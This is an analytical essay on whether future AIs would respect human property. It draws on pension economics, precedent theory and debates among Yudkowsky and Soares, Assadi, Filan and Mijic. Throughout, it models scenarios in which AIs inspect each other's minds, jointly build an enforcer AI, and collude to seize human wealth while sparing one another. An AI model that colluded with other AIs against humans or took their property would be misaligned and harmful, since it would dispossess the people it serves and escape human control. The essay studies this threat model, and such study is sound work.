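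In January 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that described a future where the heirs of today's investors own galaxies. Mowshowitz argued that if AIs could own property, they would end up with all the capital even if everyone respected humans' property rights. If humans were not losing their wealth fast enough, he expected the AIs to join forces and take it while still respecting each other's property. He thought this had often happened to groups with great wealth and little power.

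Mowshowitz also quoted Yudkowsky, who thought human property titles would bind a superhuman AI about as well as a crayon claim of ownership would bind the ocean. The comparison fits a society of AIs less well than a single AI without rivals because, unlike the ocean, AIs in a society could have property to lose and successors to worry about. Mowshowitz's own prediction is a better challenge to Assadi, because it allows AIs to care a great deal about property and still make an exception for humans. But he did not explain why less capable AIs would feel safe after human property was seized.

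### How AIs might trust each other without a track record

So far, AIs have had to judge one another by past behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might have better methods, which humans could not share.

The simplest method is for AIs to inspect each other's minds. Before signing a contract, one AI would let the other examine its workings for any intention to cheat. On AXRP, Filan said that AIs are in some ways easier to inspect than people. Developers can log an AI's training data and settings, and looking at all of its artificial neurons is far easier than looking at a person's real ones. Assadi agreed that the study of AIs' inner workings was ahead of human neuroscience.

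Even an imperfect inspection could repair most of the damage to a robber's reputation. In the earlier example, robbing a human raised the chance that an AI would rob other AIs from 2% to 20%. Suppose an inspector gives the right verdict on 95% of the AIs it examines. A clean result would lower the chance to about 1.3%, less than before the robbery, so the robber could keep the farm and its customers.

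Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if AIs' minds turn out to be too tangled to read, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could check them. This might take a lot of work, but it could be worth it, because parties that can guarantee they will keep their word can make many deals that would otherwise be too risky.

Alternatively, two AIs that could not read each other could build a third together. Each would oversee the construction, make sure the new AI would serve their joint interests, and then hand over control to it. After that, neither would have to trust the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not take part, because they could not design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

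Filan's most concrete suggestion for a future advance was detailed simulation. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to run a copy of that person through a thousand situations to see whether the person would defraud him. He and Filan thought AIs might simulate humans too, either as ems or with a model trained on human data. That would help AIs trust humans, but humans have a greater need for a way to trust AIs.

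Assadi replies that rational agents still hide information and break commitments, that neural networks are opaque, and that one side could sabotage a jointly built enforcer. He concedes that AIs will probably coordinate better than people. Sharing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, might help somewhat, though he notes that people can have their brains scanned too. But an AI that lets others inspect its mind to prove its honesty may also reveal its weaknesses and the lowest price it would accept, so it has reason to keep parts of it hidden.

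Assadi is probably right about networks like today's. His point about opacity is weaker against the other two methods, because an AI whose workings nobody can read might still build one whose workings others can read. Whether sabotage would succeed depends on whether hiding a back door in an AI is easier than finding one, and neither side gives much evidence about future AIs.

Assadi gives too little weight to his own point that less sophisticated parties may lack the skill to design or inspect a treaty bot. This could apply to the accounting AIs as much as to humans. They are older and weaker than the AIs that design the machines, and they may understand those AIs' minds little better than the couple do. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some minds may be good enough to catch swindlers, but they doubt that human minds are. Many AIs' minds may not be either. Those AIs would still have to judge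 the strongest AIs by their past conduct, including their conduct towards humans.

An inspection also covers only the AIs that already exist. The accounting AI may learn that every current AI would leave its warehouses alone, but the threat comes from a model that nobody will build for another ten years. A jointly built ruler could remove this threat if it controlled which AIs came later. But a single AI would then hold all the power, and Assadi already accepts that his argument fails in that case. The danger for humans is that a few of the strongest AIs could create such a ruler without asking the rest.

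### Roko Mijic and his critics

In August 2025, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argued on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, that AI threatens humanity with extinction. Roko Mijic, who had come to disagree with MIRI after many years, replied that the future would contain dozens or hundreds of AI designs, each running in thousands of copies or more and organised into competing firms. He wrote that a cat-food company that tried to conquer the world to make more cat food would not get far, because its competitors would be improving their flavours and governments would have specialists in preventing coups.

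Mijic granted that AIs might settle on property rights that exclude humans, and might treat humans as humans treat farm animals. But he thought it would be very hard to reach that arrangement step by step from the present world. He expected a property system to admit as many owners as possible, as Bitcoin does, because that would attract more users.

A critic answered that groups which can coordinate often collude against weaker minorities. Although nearly everyone gains from a rule against theft, the members of a strong group can gain even more from a rule that protects only them. They need enough force and a clear marker of whom they may rob, so that they don't turn on each other. The critic cited American slavery, which lasted for generations in a country with otherwise firm property rights, and thought the difference between AIs and humans would be an equally good marker.

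Mijic replied that the critic had misunderstood coordination, since no simple theory predicts who will gang up on whom. White Germans fought white Englishmen, who barely differed from them, and both sides sought allies among distant foreigners. This shows that an obvious difference does not always decide who fights whom, but the critic had said only that a clear marker makes collusion possible for a group with enough force. The foreigners in Mijic's example also had soldiers, ships or supplies to offer. Humans who could neither work nor fight would have very little to offer an alliance of AIs, so they would need allies that protected them for the sake of the rule against taking property.

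Mijic's better example was lawyers and accountants. He pointed out that they specialise in binding agreements and could, in theory, write one vast contract that left their clients with nothing. Instead they use mild protectionism to raise their fees, which is much safer and easier to organise. Someone objected that lawyers would be far more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else by several million, thought faster and had military supremacy. Lawyers also have relatives and friends who are clients, just as the men in Hume's example had wives. Even if AIs behaved just like lawyers, humans could lose much of their wealth through fees.

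Another participant doubted that the AIs would compete with one another. If they were copies of a few models, and every copy wanted the same thing, they would not care which copy owned what. Mijic answered that other firms could identify such models and shut them out of the economy. That would work only while the rest of the economy was strong enough to do without them. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question by counting all copies that work towards the same end as one AI, so a world with billions of copies could still have only one or two owners in the sense that Assadi's argument requires.

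One commenter described how two AIs might inspect each other's decision procedures and cooperate only after checking that the other would do the same. They could then agree to rob humans but never each other. Mijic thought it extremely implausible that AIs built from neural networks could do this. The commenter suspected that the whole disagreement depended on this point, and that Yudkowsky would be far more optimistic if AIs turned out to find coordination as hard as humans do.

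### Ants

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans give animals only the rights that suit human values and tastes, such as the limited laws that protect pets and ecosystems. If AIs are as far above humans as humans are above animals, they might respect human property only where doing so suits their own values and tastes.

A common version of this comparison is that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is because humans can't communicate with ants, and not, as people usually assume, because humans are so much stronger that they can take whatever they want. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if someone could explain the job and the payment to them. AIs will be able to talk to people. Assadi told Filan that he would even trade with mosquitoes if he could, giving them artificial blood in exchange for leaving people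 alone.

Filan thought that the same obstacle might still arise between AIs and humans. Humans can't explain a joint-stock company to an ant, and AIs may have forms of organisation that they can't explain to a human. Even jobs simple enough for humans to understand might not be worth describing to them.

Grace's point is a good reply to people who think trade between unequal minds is impossible. It helps the couple outside Lyon less, because they have nothing to trade. Hume thought his weak creatures could own nothing, even though they were rational and could presumably have understood an offer. Being able to talk lets humans sign contracts, appear in court and belong to the same system of property as AIs, but it doesn't give AIs a reason to keep humans in that system.

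Filan then asked whether AIs might make another leap in coordination, as large as the one humans made through language and trade. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every such leap. Assadi replied that there might be no more leaps to make, that a leap need not matter between parties already under the same law, and that humans might get upgrades that let them keep up. (Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unrealistic to augment humans enough to compete with superintelligences.) Assadi also argued that if only some AIs made the leap, the rest would worry about sharing the humans' fate.

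Filan saw that this last reply works better if many leaps lie ahead, because every AI can then expect a later one to surpass it. The dangerous case is exactly one remaining leap, since the AIs that made it would surpass humans and never be surpassed themselves. Filan thought this case unlikely but noted that the leaps would have to end eventually. After that, humans would depend on the best AIs' fear of a general strike.

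### Pigs

When Filan asked why people who fear stronger AIs still eat pigs, Assadi's main answer was that animals follow no rule against killing. He said that wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and that only weakness stops chickens, which would kill people if they were the size of dinosaurs. Filan objected that the argument had always depended only on whether the strong feared someone stronger, not on how pigs behave.

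If AIs had grown up under human law, they would at least share a rule about property with humans. But Assadi's remark about chickens applies to humans too. If a chicken earns no credit for leaving people alone, because it is too weak to do anything else, then the couple earn no credit for leaving the AIs' warehouses alone once they have no means of taking them. Humans could reply that they once had the power to refuse AIs property and chose to grant it. That would be a stronger claim than the chicken's, though AIs built long afterwards might not feel bound by it.

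Assadi also thought that the comparison with pigs exaggerated the danger. Farmers want the pigs themselves, because pork is unusually good food, whereas AIs would gain very little from the matter in human bodies. Nearly all the matter that people control is in things such as land and buildings. This offers some reassurance to people worried about being killed for raw materials, but not to those worried about losing their property, since AIs would want the land and buildings.

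Assadi's remaining answer was that AIs, unlike most people today, could not avoid thinking about stronger successors. But this foresight would change how AIs act only if they expected their successors to follow their example. An accounting AI could clearly foresee its own obsolescence and still conclude that later AIs would judge it by how it had treated other AIs, regardless of what had happened to humans.

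## Does the comparison with pensions hold?

Hanson's hope for humans started from the example of retirees. Workers outnumber retirees and could stop supporting them at any time, but mostly don't. If workers keep paying because they will be old one day, AIs that expect to become obsolete might leave idle owners' property alone for the same reason. Assadi told Filan that he did not want to rely too much on this analogy, because people have particular norms about the old. Economists have long set those norms aside and asked whether workers who cared only about themselves would still support retirees.

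Most state pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that taxes on today's workers pay for today's pensioners, and nobody saves the money for the workers' own old age. A worker of thirty therefore relies on people who may not have been born yet to pay for their pension. In Paul Samuelson's 1958 overlapping generations model of this situation, each generation works while the previous one is retired, and later retires itself.

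### Why a selfish worker might pay

Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) use a simple example in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*. Everyone lives for two periods and has 3 units of food when young and 1 when old. Nobody can store food. A person's welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the amounts they eat in the two periods, so lives can be ranked by multiplying the two amounts. Someone who neither gives nor receives food scores 3 × 1 = 3. If every young person gives 1 unit to the old, each person eats 2 units in both periods and scores 2 × 2 = 4.

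A young person could do better by giving nothing and still receiving a unit later, which scores 3 × 2 = 6. In 1975 Peter Hammond described a rule that removes this incentive. Each young person gives 1 unit if everyone before them gave, and otherwise gives nothing. A person who refuses to give gets no support in old age and scores 3, while a person who gives scores 4. Even a wholly selfish worker would therefore give, without a court to enforce the transfer.

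*A Positive Theory of Social Security Based on Reputation* (Cooley and Soares, 1999) applies this reasoning to the American state pension. In the model described in its companion article, *Privatizing Social Security* (1999), people work for three periods of fifteen years, retire for a fourth, and can vote in any period to end the scheme. If today's workers vote against paying, people in the next period lose confidence and the scheme collapses. A worker of sixty, with only a few years of contributions left and a whole retirement to come, has much more to lose from this than a worker of twenty-five. An accounting AI that already expects to be replaced soon is in much the same position as the worker of sixty.

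Cooley and Soares also found that voters would adopt such a scheme and keep it even though people would be better off overall if it had never existed. A rule protecting idle owners could likewise last among AIs that would never have chosen it if they had been free to choose any rule.

An AI that leaves the couple's farm alone gives up whatever it could have gained by seizing it, much as a worker who contributes to a pension gives up food. In return, the AI hopes to keep its warehouses when it too is idle. But the model permits many other outcomes. If nobody expects support, nobody gives any, and that outcome is just as stable. A rule that demanded 2 units from every young person could also last, although it would leave each with 1 × 3 = 3, no better off than with no scheme. Self-interest can therefore keep a pension going once people expect it, but it does not determine whether they will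 expect it in the first place or how generous it will be.

### If some generation is the last

Hammond's rule works only if no generation is known to be the last. Suppose everyone knows that the fifth generation will be the last. Nobody will support its members in old age whatever they do, so they keep all their food. The fourth generation foresees this and keeps its food too, and so on back to the first, so no generation ever supports the one before it. Among AIs, the last generation would be one that knew no better AI would ever replace it.

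The scheme can work if workers don't know which generation will be the last. In the food example, a worker who pays has 2 units when young, then 2 when old if another generation arrives and pays, or 1 if none does. Paying is worthwhile if the worker thinks the chance of another generation is above about 59%. Similarly, AIs could have a reason for restraint without being certain that progress will continue.

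However, they would have to expect their successors to share that confidence. Suppose AIs can tell that progress is slowing and that in six generations the chance of a better model will have fallen to 30%. The AIs of that generation will not pay. The generation before them will know this and refuse too, and each earlier generation can then refuse for the same reason, just as if AIs knew which generation would be the last. A forecast that progress will fade could therefore undermine the scheme long before progress fades.

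### Starting again without the old

A second weakness bears more directly on humans. Suppose the scheme has run for centuries at 1 unit per person. A young worker could restart it, which means refusing to support the old, keeping all 3 units, and telling the next generation that the scheme begins now. If the next generation agrees, the worker ends up with 3 and then 2 units, and scores 6 where an honest contributor scores 4. Prescott and Ríos-Rull picture the young moving to another island, where later generations will be born, and leaving the old behind. In their example, a young worker thanks the old for the idea and decides to "be the first old."

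It is hard to explain why the next generation should refuse. The restarters never supported anybody, but neither did the founders of the original scheme. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of Ida May Fuller, one of the first Americans to draw a Social Security pension. In today's money, she paid in about $500 and received about $500,000. After a restart, the young face the same choice as the workers who supported her, and whatever persuaded those workers ought to persuade them too. Prescott and Ríos-Rull conclude that rational people will believe in a scheme only if every generation does at least as well out of it as the founders did.

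AIs that took the couple's farm and then promised to protect every AI owner, working or idle, would be restarting the arrangement. They would ask their successors for the protection they had just denied to humans. The successors might well agree, since they would want the same from their own successors. Humans are also in Ida May Fuller's position, since they would receive protection from the AIs without ever having protected an earlier class of idle AIs.

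Hammond's rule would prevent a restart if the next generation treated the restart as an ordinary refusal to pay. In the food example, a worker gains by restarting only if there is more than about a 41% chance that the next generation will go along with it. That chance, like property, depends on what people expect of one another, so the arithmetic can't determine it.

Prescott and Ríos-Rull's solution is to give the founders less. The first young generation hands over only a third of a unit, the next hands over half, and later ones hand over three fifths, then two thirds. The transfer in period *t* is *t*/(*t* + 2), which approaches 1. The first contributors keep 2⅔ units when young and get 1½ when old, which multiplies to 4, and every other generation also scores 4. A generation that restarted the scheme would have to begin at a third of a unit and would score 4 too, so even a small loss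 or a slight doubt would deter it. If this carries over to AIs, humans would be safer with modest holdings than with most of the world's wealth, because AIs would give up little by protecting those holdings and so have little reason to start again.

The old are also safer if they hold something the young cannot make for themselves. *Social Contracts as Assets* (Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson, 1988) treats the agreement between generations as such an asset. Each old generation in effect sells it to the young, who pay through their transfers and later sell it to the next generation. The old keep the agreement because it would be worth nothing to buyers if they had broken it. But the young would have no reason to pay if they could draw up an equally good agreement for free, and a restart might let them do that.

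Physical property seems to solve the problem, since nobody can copy a field. Prescott and Ríos-Rull add a tree to their example. It bears fruit in every period, and only the first old generation owns it at the start. The young buy the tree and sell it when they are old. This market passes the test against restarting because the young on their new island would have no tree to sell. That holds even if the tree bears no fruit, in which case it works like money that only the founders could issue.

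The couple's farm is more like the tree than like a pension. But the young in the example can only buy the tree or leave it behind. They cannot take it, so the example assumes the property right that AIs might refuse to recognise. Prescott and Ríos-Rull also let an owner destroy the tree, an assumption they call crucially important. Humans could protect themselves this way only if they could destroy their property before AIs took it.

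New institutions may also cost too much. Prescott and Ríos-Rull mention earlier work by Engineer, Esteban and Sákovics in which transfers require institutions that are expensive to change, but they fault it for not modelling the institutions explicitly. The idea fits the world Assadi wants, in which AIs would have to separate their property from humans' property before they could set up new institutions. But the AIs would weigh that cost against a gain that could last as long as the humans' wealth would have.

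How quickly people can leave a scheme also matters. In earlier work, Cooley and Soares studied a baby boom, after which each pensioner has fewer workers to draw on. They found that the boom would lead voters to abandon the pension if they could do so at once, but that the scheme would never collapse if they first had to honour what they owed to people already retired. A rule that AIs could repeal only after paying off existing owners would give humans similar protection. However, Cooley and Soares assume that voters are bound to pay, and somebody would have to enforce that duty against AIs that preferred to start again.

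### How much fear would be enough

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether a restart would work. The numbers are purely illustrative. As in the earlier calculation, AIs divide the humans' share of all wealth, *s*, in proportion to what each already owns, so each gains *s*/(1 − *s*) of its original wealth. Against this gain it must set the danger of losing its own property later. Let *d* be the weight it puts on the future and *q* the chance that it will become an idle owner. Let *p* be the added chance that, once idle, it will be robbed because humans were. Seizure does not pay if

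*s*/(1 − *s*) < *d* × *q* × *p*.

Suppose an AI has property worth $100, *d* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8. If humans own 5% of all wealth, the AI gains about $5.30 from the seizure. Its expected loss is $72 multiplied by *p*, so it loses on balance if *p* is above about 7%. If humans own 40%, it loses on balance only if *p* is above about 93%. If they own more than about 42%, even the certainty of later robbery would not deter the AI.

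The earlier calculation was more favorable to humans because it assumed that a later robber would take the AI's loot along with everything else it had. The inequality above assumes that the AI spends the loot before anyone can take it. If the AI saves the loot instead, the condition becomes *s* < *d* × *q* × *p*, and much less fear is needed when the human share is high.

Both versions treat a dollar gained as equal to a dollar lost, but a cautious AI would fear ruin more than this implies. Suppose it valued wealth by its logarithm, as the workers in the food example value food, and expected a later robbery to take 90% of what it had. The table gives the value of *p* above which seizure would not benefit the AI in each case.

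| Human share of wealth | AI spends the loot at once | AI saves the loot | Cautious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| 20% | 35% | 28% | 13% |
| 40% | 93% | 56% | 31% |
| 45% | impossible | 63% | 36% |

AIs need not be cautious in this way. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value the millionth dollar as much as the first. An AI whose plans needed half the planet might readily gamble.

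The inequality also assumes that seizure costs nothing and leaves output unchanged. If the AI with $100 had to spend $3 on the fight, *p* would have to exceed only about 3% at a human share of 5%. If there were no fight but the AI lost $2 because frightened AIs worked and invested less, the threshold would be about 4.5%. That loss is less certain, because AIs that felt safe after the seizure would go on working as before. Output could even rise. If AIs could get twice as much out of the couple's land as its human managers did, the seized property would be worth more than $10 and *p* would have to exceed about 15%.

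The AIs would also disagree about *q*, their chance of ever becoming idle. At the same human share, an AI that put *q* at only 20% would need *p* to be above 29% to oppose a seizure, so a majority could favour one that the AIs nearest obsolescence opposed. *q* depends on how AI develops, and *p* depends on whether later AIs would see idle humans and idle AIs as the same case. *p* is 1 under Hammond's rule and zero after a restart that everyone accepts, in which case AIs would gain by taking even the smallest human holding.

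### What people do when they play the pension game

In Hammond's model a selfish person can have good reason to pay, but real people may not notice it. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) tested this with 77 people recruited at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The players formed lines, and each chose once whether to pay the player before them. A player who paid and was paid by the next player earned 50 guilders. If nobody paid, everyone earned 30. A player who refused to pay but was still paid earned 70, and one who paid but was not paid earned 15. After each choice, the line had a 90% chance of continuing.

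Players chose to pay in only 5 of 31 cases. In a second version, they first read advice from an earlier participant, who recommended Hammond's rule and explained why it was in everyone's interest, and they paid in 11 of 30 cases. The players also wrote full strategies, and even after reading the advice, 16 of 38 planned never to pay. When Offerman and colleagues ran these strategies against each other in a million random line-ups, the share of players who paid soon fell from 37% to 7%. Hammond's rule made the decline worse because one refusal ended the scheme for all later players. When they replaced the recommended rule with a more forgiving one, which spared players who had refused only to punish a refuser, 23% paid.

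AIs might understand the game much better than people who had just learned it, so the low rates of payment are weak evidence about them. The collapse in the simulations is more worrying, because a large minority that never paid was enough to cause it, without most players having to be foolish or selfish. A population of AIs that included many such players could stop protecting idle owners even if most of the others were willing to continue.

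Other players have been more generous, but their reasons offer little help to the couple outside Lyon. In *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, even experienced players gave fairly large amounts to the generation before them. The amounts hardly depended on whether later players could see who had given and reward them for it. If players had given mainly out of fear of the next generation, hiding the record should have reduced the gifts.

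Riedl, Schmeets and Werner (2025), in *Solidarity and Discrimination Within and Between Generations*, found similar generosity among 745 Dutch adults in 2018. Each decided how much of €80 to give to an anonymous partner who had won nothing. They gave about €31 on average, and only 6.3% gave nothing to partners of any age. Nobody could reward or punish them later. But many gave more to their own age group than to others, which gives less reason to hope that AIs will feel for owners unlike themselves.

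### Who supports real pensions, and why

Opinion polls give some support to the self-interest explanation. In a Cato Institute and YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans, 68% of those not yet drawing Social Security opposed paying more tax for it if they would not benefit. Among people under thirty, 53% wanted to protect younger workers from higher taxes even if current retirees lost benefits, while 89% of those aged 65 and over wanted to protect the retirees. Most workers expect to get something back. Gallup (2026) found that 36% of Americans who had not retired expected Social Security to be a major source of income and 43% expected it to be a minor one.

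But the reasoning in Hammond's model can hardly be why most young people support pensions. Only 29% of Americans under thirty knew that their payroll taxes went to people already retired. Across all ages, a fifth thought the government invested the money for them, and some believed they had a personal account. A worker who thinks she is saving for herself isn't rewarding the old for what they once paid to somebody else. The Cato Institute expects resistance to higher taxes if people become convinced they won't get their money's worth. AIs would presumably know how the system worked, so their support for it could not rest on the kind of misunderstanding that helps sustain human pensions.

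Support for pensions also persists when people doubt that they will benefit. Almost a third of Americans in the Cato survey believed that Social Security would not exist when they retired, yet 83% viewed it favourably. In Britain, the "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. YouGov found that people aged 18 to 34 supported keeping it by 44% to 21%. *State pension 'unaffordable' for future retirees but Britons refuse reform* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports another YouGov poll, in which 52% thought the present state pension would not be affordable for people now in their thirties and forties. Respondents still rejected measures to make it cheaper.

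Some of this goodwill may be shallow. When the investment company AJ Bell asked about making the triple lock permanent, only 14% of people aged 18 to 29 were in favour, against 68% of baby boomers (Selby, 2026, *New research explains why politicians just can't quit the state pension triple-lock*). In the United States, AARP (2026), which lobbies for older people, found that 87% of adults under fifty wanted Congress to make sure younger generations got the benefits they were earning. That question was about young people's own benefits, so the result is little evidence that they would pay for other people's.

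Love of parents could explain much of the rest. A worker whose mother draws a pension would have to support her some other way if it stopped. AIs might have no such ties, so a large part of what protects human retirees could be missing. Assadi has evidence that property can work without a special instinct behind it. He told Filan that people were hunter-gatherers for most of human history, that hunter-gatherers hardly have property rights, and that a good hunter who won't share his kill faces ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. If respect for property is a useful invention that people came to late, AIs could adopt it too. That doesn't mean they would extend it to owners who had stopped being useful. Hunter-gatherers feed people who cannot hunt by overriding the hunter's claim to his kill.

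Old people also vote, and *A Positive Theory of Social Security* explains state pensions without any binding promise from one generation to the next. In its model everyone alive votes, people care a little about their relatives in other generations, and pensions are larger where more of the population is elderly. This seems to explain what has happened in Britain better than reciprocity does. Curtice and Clegg (2026), in *What a ratchet!*, report that pensioners' living standards have grown three times as much as other people's over the past two decades, and that a typical pensioner household now has the same income as a typical working-age one. Politicians who wanted pensioners' votes would have more need to be this generous than workers who paid only to keep a bargain going.

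Pension reforms fit this explanation too. When the US Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 in 1983, the change affected only people born after 1937, who were then 45 or younger. The same law did delay an increase for existing pensioners by six months. Cooley and Soares looked for ways to replace Social Security with private savings that living voters would accept. All the ways they found relied on government debt, and so passed some of the cost to people not yet born. Reformers protect people who are retired or close to retirement partly because those people can vote against the government at the next election. Idle humans in a society of AIs might have no votes, or too few to matter.

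Governments have been bolder with private pension savings. In 2008 Argentina took over its private pension funds, worth more than $20 billion, and moved their members into the state scheme. In 2010 and 2011 Hungary threatened the future state pensions of about three million people if they stayed in private funds, and nearly all of them left. In 2014 Poland transferred about half of its private funds' assets, mostly government bonds, to the state, which then cancelled the bonds.

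Most of the people affected were still working and expected to retire on that money. They had a more direct interest in stopping the takeovers than an AI would have in saving a human's farm, but they failed. Their loss was hard to measure, though, because the governments gave them claims to a state pension in exchange, and some may have thought this fair. The takeovers also eased pressure on the three states' budgets for paying people who had already retired. The young gave up savings while the old kept drawing their pensions, the reverse of what the couple outside Lyon have to fear.

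Britain's treatment of pensioners who emigrate is closer to the couple's situation. It raises the state pension every year for those who live in Britain but freezes it for those who have moved to Canada or Australia, even if they contributed for forty years. Until 2024, Britons also lost the right to vote after fifteen years abroad. Workers in Britain have parents there and expect to grow old, and any of them might one day want to join a child in Australia. Yet few seem to regard the frozen pensions as a threat to their own, and the triple lock has continued to raise pensions at home.

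## When does a line between humans and AIs stop a precedent from spreading?

Workers in Britain who plan to stay there can see the state freeze an emigrant's pension without worrying about their own, because they think of emigrants as a separate group that they don't expect to join. AIs would have to make the same kind of judgement about the seizure of the farm outside Lyon. They would fear for their own warehouses if they saw the seizure as something that happens to idle owners, but not if they saw it as something that happens to humans.

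### What makes one case like another

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) that people who need to coordinate tend to follow precedent. They repeat what worked last time because each expects the others to do so. For example, the telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other person waited.

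Suppose that in the first few of these calls, the caller had also been the older person. Then a girl rings her grandfather, and the line goes dead. "The caller rings back" and "the older person rings back" both fit the earlier calls, but the girl should dial under the first rule and wait under the second. Lewis thought that any new case resembles an old one in countless ways, and that precedents would be useless if people didn't tend to notice the same resemblances and ignore the rest. AIs trained on human writing might notice the same resemblances humans do, but it is much harder to guess what their distant successors would notice.

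The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Precedent" (1987) that because no two cases are identical, a past decision can guide a later one only if people already have some idea of which differences matter. That idea may come from the wider culture or from the reason a court gave for its decision. Schauer also pointed out that precedent concerns future cases as well as past ones, so a judge who cares about it has to consider how later judges will interpret today's decision.

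Suppose a court run by AIs cancels the couple's deed. An ageing accounting AI would have cause for alarm if the court's reason was that the owners no longer contributed anything, but less cause if the reason was that they were human. AIs that wanted the farm without causing a panic would therefore give the narrower reason. Later courts might not believe it, though, because the newest AIs wanted the land to make better use of it than the couple did, and one day some other AI will be able to make better use of the warehouses.

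Some stopping points are easier to hold than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies at war can keep to a rule against using any poison gas without discussing it, because both can tell when someone breaks it. A rule allowing a little gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. "Take nothing from any owner" is likewise a simpler rule than "take only from owners who do too little work." Unfortunately for the couple, "take only from humans" is nearly as simple as taking nothing.

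The economist David Friedman used Schelling's idea in "A Positive Account of Property Rights" (1994) to explain why owners resist small trespasses even when resisting costs far more than they stand to lose. If a neighbour moves his fence one metre onto the couple's land, a lawsuit may cost them more than the strip is worth. But if they let it go, there is no obvious place between that metre and the farmhouse where the neighbour would expect them to start fighting. If a stream ran one metre inside the boundary, they could give up the strip and defend the land behind the stream. Human property is like the strip for AIs, so they have reason to defend it only if they see no similar line between it and their own property.

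### Grace's exception and her remedy

In a 2012 post, Grace expected one successful raid to make the next easier, except when an obvious boundary separates the looted minority from everyone else. If society had no other division as clear, looting that minority might look like a special case and a good place to stop, and nobody would assume that the next raid would go as smoothly.

She thought a clear divide would also make the first raid easier to start. If society splits into two sides, everyone can guess which side everyone else will take, so AIs could act together without needing a plot that a loyal AI could report. The AIs that refused to join might even be the ones threatened with punishment.

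She wanted to blur the line, and thought humans might be better off among a vast range of different robots and mixtures of robot and human. She thought small ties of trade and friendship would also help, by making it less obvious who would side with whom. The worst plan, in her view, was to separate the two groups clearly from the start, with different laws or wholly separate systems, as between foreign nations. Assadi draws a similar conclusion from past conquests. He guesses that AIs are most likely to seize human property if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs meets humanity suddenly, and less likely to if many kinds of AI develop slowly inside organisations they share with humans. By this standard, the American state laws that deny AIs legal personhood are a poor start.

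Mixtures of human and AI would make it harder to define whom the AIs were robbing. The AIs would have to decide how to treat ems, a woman who did half her thinking on rented hardware, and an AI that had taken on a dead man's business, name and memories. Owners close to the line have reason to object, because a slight shift would put them on the wrong side. Assadi recalls the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who accepted discrimination against Jews until the Nazis applied it to Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation.

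Mixed ownership would blur the line between humans and AIs less than mixed minds would. If humans and AIs each hold half the shares in a shipping company, a register lists who owns which shares. AIs could cancel the human half without touching the ships, and every AI shareholder's stake would double. Debts would tie the two groups together more firmly. If an AI bank has lent money against the couple's farm and the thief refuses to honor the mortgage, the bank loses money at once. That gives it a reason to object even if it isn't worried about precedent, although the thief could remove that reason by repaying the loan.

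### A ruler who shares the spoils

Buying silence is a general problem for anyone who hopes that owners will defend one another. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem in human politics as a game in which a ruler can rob either of two groups of citizens. The ruler falls only if both groups resist. A group that resists alone achieves nothing and ends up worse off, so the ruler can rob one group and keep the other from resisting by giving it a share of the takings. The groups also own and want different things, so without someone to coordinate them, they struggle to agree on which of the ruler's acts to resist together.

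If the game happens only once, the group that gets the bribe has no reason to turn it down. It may do so if the game goes on, because it could be the next victim and would then need the other group's help. Suppose the newest AIs are the ruler. They plan to rob the AIs that run the ships, and they offer the accounting AIs $5 billion to stay out of it. Resisting would cost the accounting AIs another $3 billion, so they would give up $8 billion in all. (The figures are invented for this example and are not Weingast's.)

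The accounting AIs' own $30 billion is safe as long as they stand with the shipping AIs. If they abandon the shipping AIs, they face the newest AIs alone and could lose all of it in any later year. Assume they discount future losses by 5% a year. If the risk is 1% a year, their expected loss has a present value of about $4.8 billion, and they take the bribe. If the risk is 3% a year, that value rises to about $10.9 billion, and they refuse. They start refusing at a risk of about 1.9% a year.

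Weingast's mechanism works between groups that can protect each other, and idle humans without weapons or votes can't protect anyone. An accounting AI that abandoned the shipping AIs would lose an ally it needed. If it abandons humans, it loses no one who could have helped it, and it can still count on the shipping AIs. Its own risk hardly rises unless the shipping AIs see its behavior during the seizure as a sign of how it would treat them.

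One of Weingast's own examples shows the difference. In England in the early 1680s, the Tories went along with Charles II when he attacked the rival Whigs' hold on local government. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined forces against James in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and afterwards drew up a declaration of acts that no king could commit. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, points out that constitutions often come out of such crises. The Tories could repair their mistake because the Whigs were still strong enough to help them. AIs that had helped to ruin humans would not have that help when they became targets themselves.

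A public list of forbidden acts gives everyone the same signal to resist, and it can also coordinate the officials who would have to carry out a seizure. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that if the law's limits are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does, officials can better judge what their colleagues will do when told to violate people's rights. The AI in charge of the land registry might refuse an order to strike out the couple's names if it expected the AIs at the bank and the police to refuse too. A well-known law protecting every owner would therefore help humans a lot. But a well-known law protecting only AIs would be just as effective at coordinating the same officials to carry out the order.

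Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, give a reason to think such a partial law might not last. They model how ordinary people could enforce rules without a central power, by refusing to deal with offenders or damaging their reputations. In the model, this works only if the institution that sets the rules has certain qualities, including stability, openness, clarity and universality. *The logic of commitment*, a chapter on the rule of law, likewise links people's ability to commit themselves to a legal system with the equality of its laws.

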